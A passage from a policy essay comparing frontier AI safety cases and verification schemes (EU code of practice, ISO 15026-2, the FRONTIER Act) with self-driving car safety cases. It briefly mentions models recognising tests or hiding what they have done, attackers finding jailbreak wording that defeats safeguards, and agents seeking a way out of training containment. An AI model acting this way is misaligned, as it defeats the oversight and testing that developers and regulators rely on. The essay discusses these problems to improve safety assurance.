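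The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. They missed their original 2025 deadline, and their draft on quality management went out for public comment only that October. These standards mainly serve uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. For frontier models, the code of practice serves in place of standards until suitable ones exist.

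The code partly fills the role that the AVSC's list of core topics had in California, because it sets out what developers should cover. But independent experts led the drafting of the code, with companies among many contributors, whereas the AVSC's members wrote their list themselves. The code was therefore less likely to just record what its users already did.

There is still no standard for judging the argument in a frontier AI safety case. An AI developer could use ISO 15026-2, the general standard on assurance cases that Waymo's auditors applied, but it includes no prompts to consider whether a model can recognise a test or hide what it has done. OpenAI's guidelines touch on such problems, but they are one company's proposal.

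The FRONTIER Act would let the verifiers fill this gap. Each applicant for a licence would submit its own benchmarks, measurements and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. Commerce would set minimum requirements and revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods became obsolete. Several private standards would then compete under government supervision, which suits a field that changes quickly. Developers could choose the verifier with the easiest methods, although verifiers should be discouraged from being too lenient by the threat of losing their licences.

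Timing is the largest difference from automated driving. California's DMV could borrow its core elements from the AVSC because the industry had already written them down. The U.S. House of Representatives text directs AI developers to build "widely-accepted" practices into their frameworks, but there may be few to adopt, so the law would have to create demand for standards before they existed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise.

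### A bounded task and a human benchmark

The comparison with cars may also fail more fundamentally, because a general-purpose model has neither a defined set of conditions to test nor a human safety record to beat. The campus shuttle has one task, on one route, at set hours, and people have driven such routes for a century, so the company can compare its crash rate with theirs. A general-purpose model writes software, answers medical questions and operates other programs for anyone with an account, and no person does the same job. Its developer therefore can't easily say what "safe enough" means, and the safety case could become the paper safety that engineers warn about.

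Weaknesses in AI testing support this objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse a system. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that critics say safety cases create a false sense of assurance even in older industries with much narrower tasks.

They answer that a safety case can set limits without restricting the model to one task. It can specify who has access, which safeguards are running and how much the model may change before the argument no longer applies. In their sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model, while an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The argument then concerns a few catastrophic outcomes and the abilities a model would need to cause them. A developer can test whether its model can guide a novice through making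 a nerve agent without predicting every question about chemistry.

Frontier AI can also be measured against a benchmark, even though it has no human driver for comparison. Buhl and colleagues use an absolute limit on the yearly chance of a disaster. The FRONTIER Act suggests a relative benchmark, because it counts help with a weapon only if that help is not publicly available. To measure what a model adds to the existing danger, an evaluator could give one group of volunteers the model and another group a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless substitute task.

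Cars are also less bounded than the objection assumes, as the Tempe crash and SOTIF's search for unknown hazards both show.

But the reply has a weakness that better tests won't remove. ISO's calculation assumes that failures occur at a steady rate, which a long enough test can estimate. Nobody aims the low sun at the angle where the shuttle's camera fails, but a person who wants to misuse a model searches for wording that defeats its safeguards. Once she finds it, she can use it a thousand times and post it online. A model that refused 10,000 harmful requests in testing may therefore have no meaningful failure rate against a determined attacker, who needs only one successful request that the testers didn't try.

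The objection is therefore strongest against a claim that a released model is safe for everyone to use, and weaker against a claim about containment during training, such as "no agent can reach the open internet." The developer controls the training environment and can list its connections, much as the shuttle company can list the streets on its route. The agents may still look for a way out, so the team has to test the barriers against something that is trying to get past them.
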